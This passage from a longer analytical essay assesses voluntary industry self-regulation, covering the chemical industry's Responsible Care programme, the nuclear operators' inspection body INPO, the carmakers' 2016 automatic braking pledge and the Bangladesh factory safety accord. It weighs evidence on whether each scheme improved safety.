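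This can explain why members didn't cut their pollution faster than other firms, but not why they would pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership may work as a form of insurance against accusations of negligence, so members come under less pressure and have less reason to spend money on pollution control.

### What outside auditors changed

By 2002, some members had begun to distance themselves from the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules then covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Members were therefore increasingly promising to do what the law already required.

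The association responded by requiring every member to run a management system, meaning a set of procedures for planning, carrying out, checking and correcting its safety and environmental work. Accredited outside auditors had to certify the system after visiting the firm's headquarters and some of its plants. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They must renew the certificate every three years.

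King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need informed outsiders who could impose sanctions, and they cited the nuclear operators' inspection body, which is backed by a federal regulator. Responsible Care now had outside auditors, but they had no comparable power to punish a firm.

Two studies tested the reform by comparing changes after 2005 at members' plants with those at other chemical plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

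Neither study rules out a modest improvement. At the rate of serious accidents in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the accident study's 10,315 yearly observations would include only about 130, too few to detect a small change reliably. The 2013 draft of the emissions study, which used a somewhat different sample, found hints that members' emissions had begun to fall faster in 2009 and 2010. The effect may have been slow to appear, but two years of data are weak evidence for this.

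Certification probably changed so little mainly because the auditors examined management systems rather than emissions. A firm that set itself easy targets, documented them well and reviewed them on schedule could pass. In terms of the decision rule, the audits raised the chance of catching a firm that lacked proper procedures, but did little to expose one that had good procedures and polluted heavily.

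Accidents differ because firms already had good reasons to prevent them. Li and colleagues suggest that plants would have followed the safety requirements even without an auditor. By 2005 the law also covered most of the programme's original requirements, so auditors had less to add.

Certifying management systems sometimes works. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also requires procedures rather than results. Vidovic and colleagues review the research on that standard and consider two studies the most systematic. Those studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found that certification indicated that a firm was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. The evidence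 on Responsible Care is closer to this last finding.

### The industry's own account

The industry regards the programme as a success. Charlotte Bertrand, a senior director at the American Chemistry Council, testified to Congress on the industry's behalf that the council's more than 150 member companies had shown their commitment to health and safety through Responsible Care for over 37 years. The council reports in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) that since 2017, members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses among employees has fallen by 26 percent, and the most serious class of process-safety events by 24 percent. Members' plants have undergone more than 2,000 audits since 2004.

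The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record Employee Safety Performance* (2026) also reports that the council's members are five times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. These comparisons can't show what the programme contributed. Members may have differed from other firms before they joined, and a large chemical company has little in common with a small furniture workshop. The council's ratios don't correct for such differences, as the studies of accidents tried to do.

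The timing of the improvement is also hard to connect with the programme. According to the trade publication 3E, the employee injury rate in 2023 was 17 percent lower than in 2017 and 16 percent lower than in 2022, so nearly all of the improvement came in the last year. Certification had been compulsory since 2005, so something else must have changed around 2023. The council's president, Chris Jahn, credits the programme's gradual development and the training it gives to members, which may partly explain the drop.

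Progress on pollution has been more mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. The intensity of sulphur oxide emissions fell by 39 percent and that of greenhouse gas emissions by 14 percent, but total emissions of both could have fallen by less if production grew. As in the earlier studies, members have done better on injuries than on toxic pollution, though without figures for other firms it is impossible to say how much of either trend is due to Responsible Care.

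### Why the industry kept it

Members had good reason to keep the programme even if it did little about pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical firm hurt the others. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care, particularly when the accident was at a member's plant. The programme therefore protected the firms' shared reputation, which was a large part of its original purpose.

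Members also got some relief from regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace-safety agency carried out fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections at members' plants. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, because accidents and complaints can also bring inspectors to a plant. But planned inspections don't depend on a plant's current conduct, so members appear to have benefited from membership itself.

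A firm could stay in Responsible Care while spending little more than it chose to. A company in financial trouble could postpone an investment in pollution control, set a lower target and remain a member in good standing. The banks had to leave their alliance to escape the political pressure that came with membership, and RBC had to withdraw its 2030 targets because outsiders could have checked them. A chemical firm never had to withdraw anything, because the code didn't commit it to a particular result. The programme's long life therefore shows that membership was worth the money, but it shows very little about how much members would spend to prevent pollution.

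## The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a scheme with much heavier penalties than the chemical industry's, whose association never expelled a member for ignoring its code. No law requires companies to join INPO, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously since 1979.

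### Why the operators depended on each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had very minor effects on health, but it badly damaged public trust in nuclear power. The presidential commission that investigated it told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal ones. By then some executives had reached the same conclusion. One of INPO's founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation." The utilities set up INPO in December 1979.

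Before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had mostly kept to themselves. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that the accident showed them they would survive or fail together. After another accident at one badly run plant, the public might turn against all of them, and the government could close well-run plants too.

The utilities were also partly liable for each other's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the cover the law required at about 660 million dollars.

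Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but they mainly risked stricter rules and lower share prices. A utility could lose a plant that had cost billions and could be used only for nuclear power.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who came for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing its report.

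INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO names only the plants with a 1. Such a meeting was probably easier to arrange with 26 chief executives than it would have been with the chemical association's 180 or so member firms.

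The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company, covers the utilities' own losses from accidents, such as damage and decontamination, and charges less to insure sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would replace INPO's oversight, and none had ever tried. According to the National Commission, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any utility that quit.

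If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's president can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO's policy on breaches of federal rules is to tell the utility first, so that the utility can report the breach itself, and to make sure the regulator finds out if the utility doesn't.

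A nuclear operator that resigned from INPO would put its insurance at risk and alarm its regulator, unlike a bank that leaves the climate alliance. It would also save fairly little in dues, since INPO's budget of about $110 million averages $5 million a year for each of its 22 members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites Jeff Place, INPO's head of industry strategy, as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The repairs and training that INPO asks for can cost far more than the dues, but a utility would need many of them anyway to keep its plant running.

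### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter, which Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately, but found the management defensive. In the autumn of 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

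On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The National Commission credits INPO's warnings with prompting the order. Pate's letter instead attributes it to six engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, and when that had no effect they went to the NRC. Stello (1988) writes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the agency issued the order after its own investigators had confirmed the information it received.

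The company's internal investigators later heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive in the months before the shutdown. INPO had raised the plant's grade during roughly the same period. Its inspectors had correctly identified weak supervision, but a two-week visit could miss the sleeping because operators could stay awake while inspectors were there.

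INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and drew up a recovery plan that focused on the plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the real problem was senior management and that any improvements were "not likely to be sustained." The company's second-in-command disputed this, saying an outside consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the firm's president told Pate the opposite. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganised.

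In December the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, but it gave in after Pate insisted. The records described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the head of the board committee, with copies for every director. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Within three weeks the company had sent it to the NRC and accepted full responsibility. Its president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). Later that year the company received the largest civil penalty yet imposed on a utility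 with a reactor licence (NRC, 1988).

INPO warned the company for more than two years without getting the changes it wanted, though the case is usually told as proof of INPO's power. Peach Bottom kept its licence to operate for over a year after its first grade of 5, which the National Commission writes triggers a shutdown. The company's board acted only after a federal order closed the plant. INPO's main contribution was to prevent the executives from putting all the blame on the operators, because the directors could hardly dismiss criticism from their own industry as coming from an ignorant regulator.

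### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

American reactors have become much more reliable since the 1980s, and none has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. The median plant now produces more than 93 percent of its maximum possible output. Emergency shutdowns are rarer, although they rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO and its members took steps to reverse that rise.

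By 2030, INPO also wants to halve the number of less serious failures that could lead to worse ones. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging." A year later, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said the industry had beaten its target every year. Outsiders can do little to check which account is more accurate, because INPO keeps each plant's results confidential.

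It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the overall improvement. Economists could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The federal government also tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and plant ownership changed. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* links deregulation and mergers to a 10 percent rise in operating efficiency, mostly through fewer and shorter outages.

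Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. This seems to be Khan's 1998 master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, which added INPO to an existing computer model of a utility. A simulation like this can show how INPO might help, but can't measure INPO's actual effect on shutdowns.

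INPO has probably improved safety, though nobody has managed to estimate by how much. The best reason to think so is that it examines matters the NRC mostly leaves alone, such as how well a company's headquarters runs its plants. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does," but he has a reason to praise it, since he uses the industry's safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections.

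### Secrecy and missed problems

INPO shows a plant's grade to the utility, its fellow chief executives and the insurer, but not to the public. INPO says that employees speak frankly to its inspectors only because they trust it to keep what they say private. This is plausible, and secrecy hasn't made INPO ineffective, because an insurer and other chief executives can put more pressure on a utility than most newspapers can. But the public can't check how strict INPO is. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

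The most serious known lapse was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had been developing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. After this near-miss, INPO began special inspections in 2003 for leaks in systems that carry boric acid, and in 2004 it published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

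Federal inspectors missed the corrosion too, which is a fair defense against the charge that INPO was unusually lax. But it also suggests that two sets of inspectors can overlook the same kind of problem.

### Whether it survived competition

When utilities founded INPO, most were local monopolies whose regulated prices let them recover their costs from customers. From around 2000, about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

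In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared the plants that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold plants. Her explanation, in an article for LSE (2014), is that an unsafe event can close a plant for a long time, and an owner paid at market prices loses the profit from every day of closure. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected several problems with the data and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009.

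Neither study found that competition made plants less safe on the measures it used, but those measures are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The profit motive can also work against safety, because an owner loses money while a plant is closed and so has a reason to postpone inspections that require closing it. Davis-Besse's owner had persuaded the NRC to let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which the agency wanted the lid inspected.

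Cheap gas and renewable power later put more pressure on the industry, and some reactors closed. The country had 104 in 2010 and has about 95 now. Operators responded by asking for lighter federal oversight (InsuranceNewsNet, *Nuclear industry push for reduced oversight gaining traction*), but none left INPO.

INPO has scaled back somewhat. Its budget rose from 99 million dollars in 2010 to 110 million today, which is a cut of roughly a quarter after inflation. Since 2021 it has alternated full inspections by 18 to 25 people with shorter visits by a basic team of four, so a good plant gets a full inspection about every four years instead of every two. INPO says this lets it concentrate on weaker plants, and it now monitors data from all plants continuously. One could call this dilution, though the plants' better performance partly justifies it.

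### The position in 2026

Two developments in 2026 could weaken the scheme more than competition did. The first is a possible cut in federal inspections. According to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), the NRC was considering a plan in March to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent, and those for emergency preparedness by 56 percent. An NRC official argued that these inspections now find little because operators have good practices, but a colleague told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. If the NRC relies more on INPO, it may also weaken INPO, whose influence may depend on federal enforcement. When Philadelphia Electric's directors listened to Pate, a federal order had already closed their plant.

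The other is the arrival of new companies. Camacho reports that by April only one of nine firms in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own rules for small reactors. Many of these firms are years away from selling power, so their absence isn't yet a refusal, and insurers may eventually push them to join. But if one of them had an accident while outside INPO, the older operators would suffer too. INPO avoided this kind of free riding for decades because everyone with a reactor was a member.

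### What was special about the nuclear industry

The subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a talk by former INPO head Ellis (2015), asks why the model works and "why can't it be replicated?" The National Commission was more hopeful, but it saw several obstacles to copying INPO in offshore drilling. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear utilities, guard their technology from each other and worry about antitrust law. Utilities had fewer secrets to protect, because they ran similar reactors and mostly sold power in different places.

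That lack of competition may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going. By the time many members had to compete, inspections were routine and insurance depended on them. Even then, a plant that shared a better way to maintain its pumps was unlikely to lose customers. Sharing would be harder for companies whose safety knowledge overlaps with their commercial secrets, which is a problem for proposals to create a similar body for AI.

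Shared liability and the regulator seem harder to do without. Liability gave each operator a financial stake in the other operators' conduct, and the insurer made it expensive to leave INPO. The regulator could close a plant when persuasion failed, as it did at Peach Bottom.

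## The carmakers' automatic braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund. Unlike INPO's members, the carmakers risked little more than bad publicity if they broke their word, but all of them met the main deadline. The 20 companies sold more than 99 percent of the country's new cars, so hardly any carmaker was left outside the pledge to free ride.

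### What they promised

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to monitor the road ahead. When the software calculates that a crash is likely, it warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. If the driver doesn't react in time, it applies the brakes.

NHTSA and IIHS gave no cost per vehicle when they announced the pledge, so it is hard to say how costly it was. NHTSA reported that most of the leaders in the first year were luxury brands, and Consumer Reports, a non-profit product tester, found automatic braking standard on only 19 percent of 2017 models. This suggests that cost mattered to the makers of cheaper cars, who could also charge extra for automatic braking as long as it was optional. But nearly every carmaker had made the same promise, so no company had to worry that keeping it would make its cars more expensive than its competitors'.

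IIHS (2016) announced that carmakers had agreed to make automatic braking standard by 1 September 2022 on virtually all cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded. The deadline for trucks of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds was September 2025. "Virtually all" meant 95 percent of the vehicles a company built in the production year that began on the deadline, so companies had until the end of August 2023 to reach that share for the lighter vehicles. Each company reported its percentage every year, and NHTSA and IIHS published the figures by name. The companies counted the vehicles themselves, but anyone could buy one of their cars and test it.

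The performance standard was low. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could hit the obstacle at 15 mph and still pass. The pledge did not require cars to brake for pedestrians.

### Who was early and who was late

The table gives the percentage of light vehicles that some of the makers built with conforming brakes, in production years ending in August.

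| Maker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

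Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had automatic braking on nearly all their cars from the start. Audi and Volvo joined them in 2019. Ten makers had reached the target by 2020, 12 by 2021 and 15 by 2022. The last five to reach it were General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche, all in the final year, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

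The pledge had no interim targets, so a company could do very little for years without breaking it. General Motors built more than two million vehicles without automatic braking in 2017 alone. But the published figures did let outsiders criticize companies that lagged. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of Consumer Reports said that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were "letting their customers down." He added that if they continued to lag, it would show the need for a compulsory standard. Mitsubishi's share of vehicles with automatic braking rose from 5 percent that year to 92 percent two years later, though it is impossible to tell whether the criticism contributed.

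Jaguar Land Rover's figures could be zero even when its cars had automatic brakes. Consumer Reports found the brakes standard on all of the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that they met the pledge's requirements, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Its jump to 60 percent may therefore partly reflect better reporting.

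Monitoring also stopped too early, because a company no longer had to report once it had reached 95 percent. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) notes that Honda fell back to 93 percent in 2022 because of supply problems. Outsiders knew this only because Honda was still reporting. BMW and Tesla had stopped, so a similar drop at either company could have gone unnoticed. Still, Honda recovered within a year, and most of the companies that had been behind made their largest gains during the same shortages.

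The promise about heavier trucks looks weaker. The 2016 announcement called for automatic braking on virtually all trucks in that class. By 2023, IIHS was describing the target as 95 percent of a company's entire production, heavy and light vehicles combined. General Motors already met that target with automatic braking on just 6 percent of its heavier trucks. Ford had reached 78 percent and Stellantis 47 percent, while Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs. If the later description is the actual target, this part of the pledge was diluted, because a company can now meet it while equipping few of its heavier trucks.

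### The effect on crashes

IIHS research found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking have about half as many rear-end crashes. A warning alone cuts them by nearly a third, so the braking accounts for only part of the benefit. From its research, IIHS first projected that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised this to 42,000 and 20,000. IIHS had helped negotiate the pledge, so its estimates are not independent.

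Even when carmakers fully keep a pledge about new cars, the equipment takes a long time to become common on the road. In 2021, 12 carmakers had already met the target, but automatic braking was standard on only 10 percent of the cars and 18 percent of the SUVs in use, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped*.

It is also unclear how many of these brakes were fitted because of the pledge. Nearly every maker signed, so there is no comparison group, as with INPO. Companies had other reasons to fit them, since IIHS and Consumer Reports gave better ratings to cars with good systems, and NHTSA listed the technology in its safety information for buyers. Toyota and Audi might well have reached 95 percent without the pledge. It probably mattered more to the companies that were behind. General Motors climbed slowly for years and then gained 25 percentage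 points in the last year allowed, and Stellantis gained 53 points in the year before that. A general market trend is unlikely to have produced such large jumps so close to the deadline.

### The case for a binding rule

The main argument for the pledge was speed. NHTSA thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a regulation, and estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner.

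In January 2016, two months before the carmakers announced their pledge, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to make automatic braking compulsory. They argued that nobody could enforce a voluntary commitment, that this one left out a system which adds force when a driver brakes too gently, and that its tests were easier than the government's own. When the pledge came out, they called it a "backroom deal" in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition*. That was a little unfair, because NHTSA published minutes of its meetings with the carmakers and had also met the consumer groups. But the consumer groups did not take part when the companies worked out the terms.

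NHTSA took a year to answer the petition. The petitioners sued over the delay in November 2016, as Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016) describes, and NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. Its Federal Register notice (2017) gives the pledge as one of the reasons. NHTSA also cited its changes to the safety ratings and warned that a standard written too early might hold back a technology that was improving quickly. It left open the possibility of a later rule.

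The same notice states that research and rulemaking often take six to ten years before a requirement is fully in place. On that estimate, a rule begun in 2016 would have taken full effect between 2022 and 2026. The pledge may therefore have saved between zero and four years.

The critics were right that the pledge helped to delay a binding rule, at least in that NHTSA used it to justify refusing one. NHTSA also had other objections, so it is less clear that it would have acted without the pledge. Congress still ordered NHTSA to write a standard in November 2021, when most of the makers had already reached the target. IIHS president David Harkey argued in 2023 that the coming regulation would lock in and extend what the carmakers had achieved voluntarily.

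### The 2024 rule and the lawsuit

The rule NHTSA issued in May 2024 is much more demanding than the pledge, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
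| Deadline for light vehicles | Production year ending August 2023 | September 2029 |
| If a vehicle falls short | The maker's published percentage is lower | The maker can't legally sell it |

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark matters because most fatal pedestrian crashes happen then, and IIHS had found that most existing systems worked poorly at night.

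The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 NHTSA made small changes and kept the rest. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would annoy drivers and make cars more expensive without doing much for safety. On 17 January 2025 the association asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

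Three days later the Trump administration took office and ordered agencies to review recent regulations. In February 2025 the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and it was still on hold in spring 2026. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public has 60 days to comment, and NHTSA is also asking whether the requirements are practicable and whether they would cause cars to brake for no reason. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes a final decision, which could both delay and weaken the rule.

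NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. The agency also worries, in a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that some makers might be unable to certify their cars and so be barred from selling them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years and 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers are ready for the rule, because a system that meets the pledge may fall far short of the rule's requirements.

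A tougher test that IIHS introduced in 2024 provides better evidence that carmakers could improve quickly. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that only three of the first ten small SUVs did well, but by February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did. The two groups contained different vehicles, and a car could do well by greatly reducing the force of a crash, whereas the rule requires it to avoid contact. Even so, the improvement suggests that the NHTSA administrator's description, "has not progressed as much as expected", is at best incomplete.

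### Why they kept the pledge and fought the rule

The decision rule explains both. Keeping the pledge cost fairly little and brought better safety ratings. A company that fell short was also certain to be noticed, because its percentage appeared in a public table, unlike the outcomes of the emissions targets that companies silently dropped. The 2024 rule raises the cost and offers carmakers little extra benefit, since buyers can't easily see how well a car brakes for a pedestrian at night.

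The lawsuit doesn't prove that the pledge was insincere. A company that is unsure whether its engineers can meet a standard might accept it as a goal and still oppose it as a law, because breaking the law would lose it sales rather than just embarrass it. But besides the industry's complaints about timing and legal risk, Bozzella denied that the stricter standard would make people much safer, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's estimate of the lives it would save.

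The carmakers have a perfect record partly because their promise was modest and had a number and a date, which made it easier to keep than an ambitious or vague one. Downs and colleagues give the similar example of orchestras that play easier pieces. The pledge still brought slow companies up to a level that Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had reached by 2017, and millions of ordinary cars got a feature that had mostly been limited to expensive ones. The 2024 rule requires performance that many current cars can't reliably deliver, and the carmakers' response to it suggests that they would not have promised anything similar voluntarily.

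## The Bangladesh factory safety accord

From 2013, more than 200 clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions about safety in the Bangladeshi factories that supplied them. Unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, the contract was legally enforceable, and the unions later took two brands to arbitration. Several large American retailers refused to sign and set up their own scheme with weaker legal duties, so we can compare a contract with something closer to a pledge in the same country and the same years.

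### Rana Plaza and the audits before it

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories above a bank and shops. The bank and shops stayed closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in to work. The building collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people.

Brands rarely own the factories that make their clothes. Before 2013 they mostly relied on voluntary codes of conduct and hired auditors to check that suppliers followed them. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza shortly before the collapse. The brand that paid for an audit normally owned the findings. Some brands said they had noticed dangers at another factory, Garib & Garib, and stopped ordering from it before a fire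 there killed 21 workers in 2010. But they hadn't told other buyers or the authorities, so the factory kept running.

Unions and campaigners had already offered the brands a binding alternative. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) describes how PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed the agreement in March 2012 and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. The agreement needed at least four major buyers to take effect. Gap helped write the text but declined to sign. In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen factory killed 112 workers, but even then no other brand joined.

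Less than three weeks after Rana Plaza, H&M announced that it would sign a new version of the safety agreement, and nearly 40 companies followed within days. The main terms were close to those the brands had refused a few months earlier. The companies won some concessions, but the obvious difference was the greater pressure they were under.

### Two schemes

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) bound brands for five years. An independent chief inspector would examine their suppliers and publish the reports within six weeks. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out any necessary repairs by a deadline and stop buying from any that refused. The brand also had to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable for the supplier, or help in another way, such as with loans. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and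 enforce the award in the courts of its home country.

Gap and Walmart led the rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which began in July 2013 and also included Target. Donaghey and Reinecke write that critics had attacked its members for rejecting the Accord because it was legally binding.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 200 brands from Europe, North America and Asia, plus unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America |
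| Who runs it | Equal numbers of union and company representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board dominated by business, with unions as advisers |
| Largest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Inspection reports | Public | Public |
| Orders from Bangladesh | Kept up for two years, if commercially viable | No commitment |
| Factories that don't repair | Cut off | Cut off |
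| Leaving early | No provision for it | After two years, with a year's notice |
| If a brand breaks its word | Binding arbitration | No arbitration |

The legal contrast between the Accord and the Alliance is easy to exaggerate. Fasterling, in *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite*, points out that joining either scheme was voluntary and that the Alliance's members also took on binding duties, including funding. But the Alliance left help with repairs to a voluntary loan programme that the brands controlled, according to The Daily Star's *Thinking beyond Accord and Alliance*.

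The more important difference was that companies that signed the Accord made their promises to parties who could enforce them. In an earlier American lawsuit, a labour rights group tried to enforce Walmart's code of conduct on behalf of factory workers. According to Donaghey and Reinecke, Walmart argued that the workers had no standing to sue because the code existed to protect the company's reputation.

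### What the inspectors found

The Accord and the Alliance agreed on common technical standards because many factories supplied members of both. The Accord carried out 1,454 initial inspections and referred 34 factories to a government panel because the buildings might be an immediate threat to life. The Alliance carried out 662 inspections and referred 26 factories for the same reason.

By September 2016, the Accord had cut off 41 factories, about 3 percent of those it initially inspected. The Alliance had suspended 97, about 15 percent, and was stepping up action against another 138. The Alliance's suspensions show that brands could punish factories even when no union could sue the brands. They don't show that the Alliance was stricter than the Accord, because it may have had worse suppliers or given up on them sooner.

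Losing every Accord buyer at once was a severe penalty for a factory. At BEO Apparel, which supplied the supermarket chain Lidl, managers dismissed 48 workers who had attended a meeting about safety. The Accord ordered the factory to take them back, but it refused. After a violent confrontation, the owner closed that factory and another one because Accord brands could no longer buy from either. The penalty also hurt the workers it was meant to protect, who received severance pay but lost their jobs.

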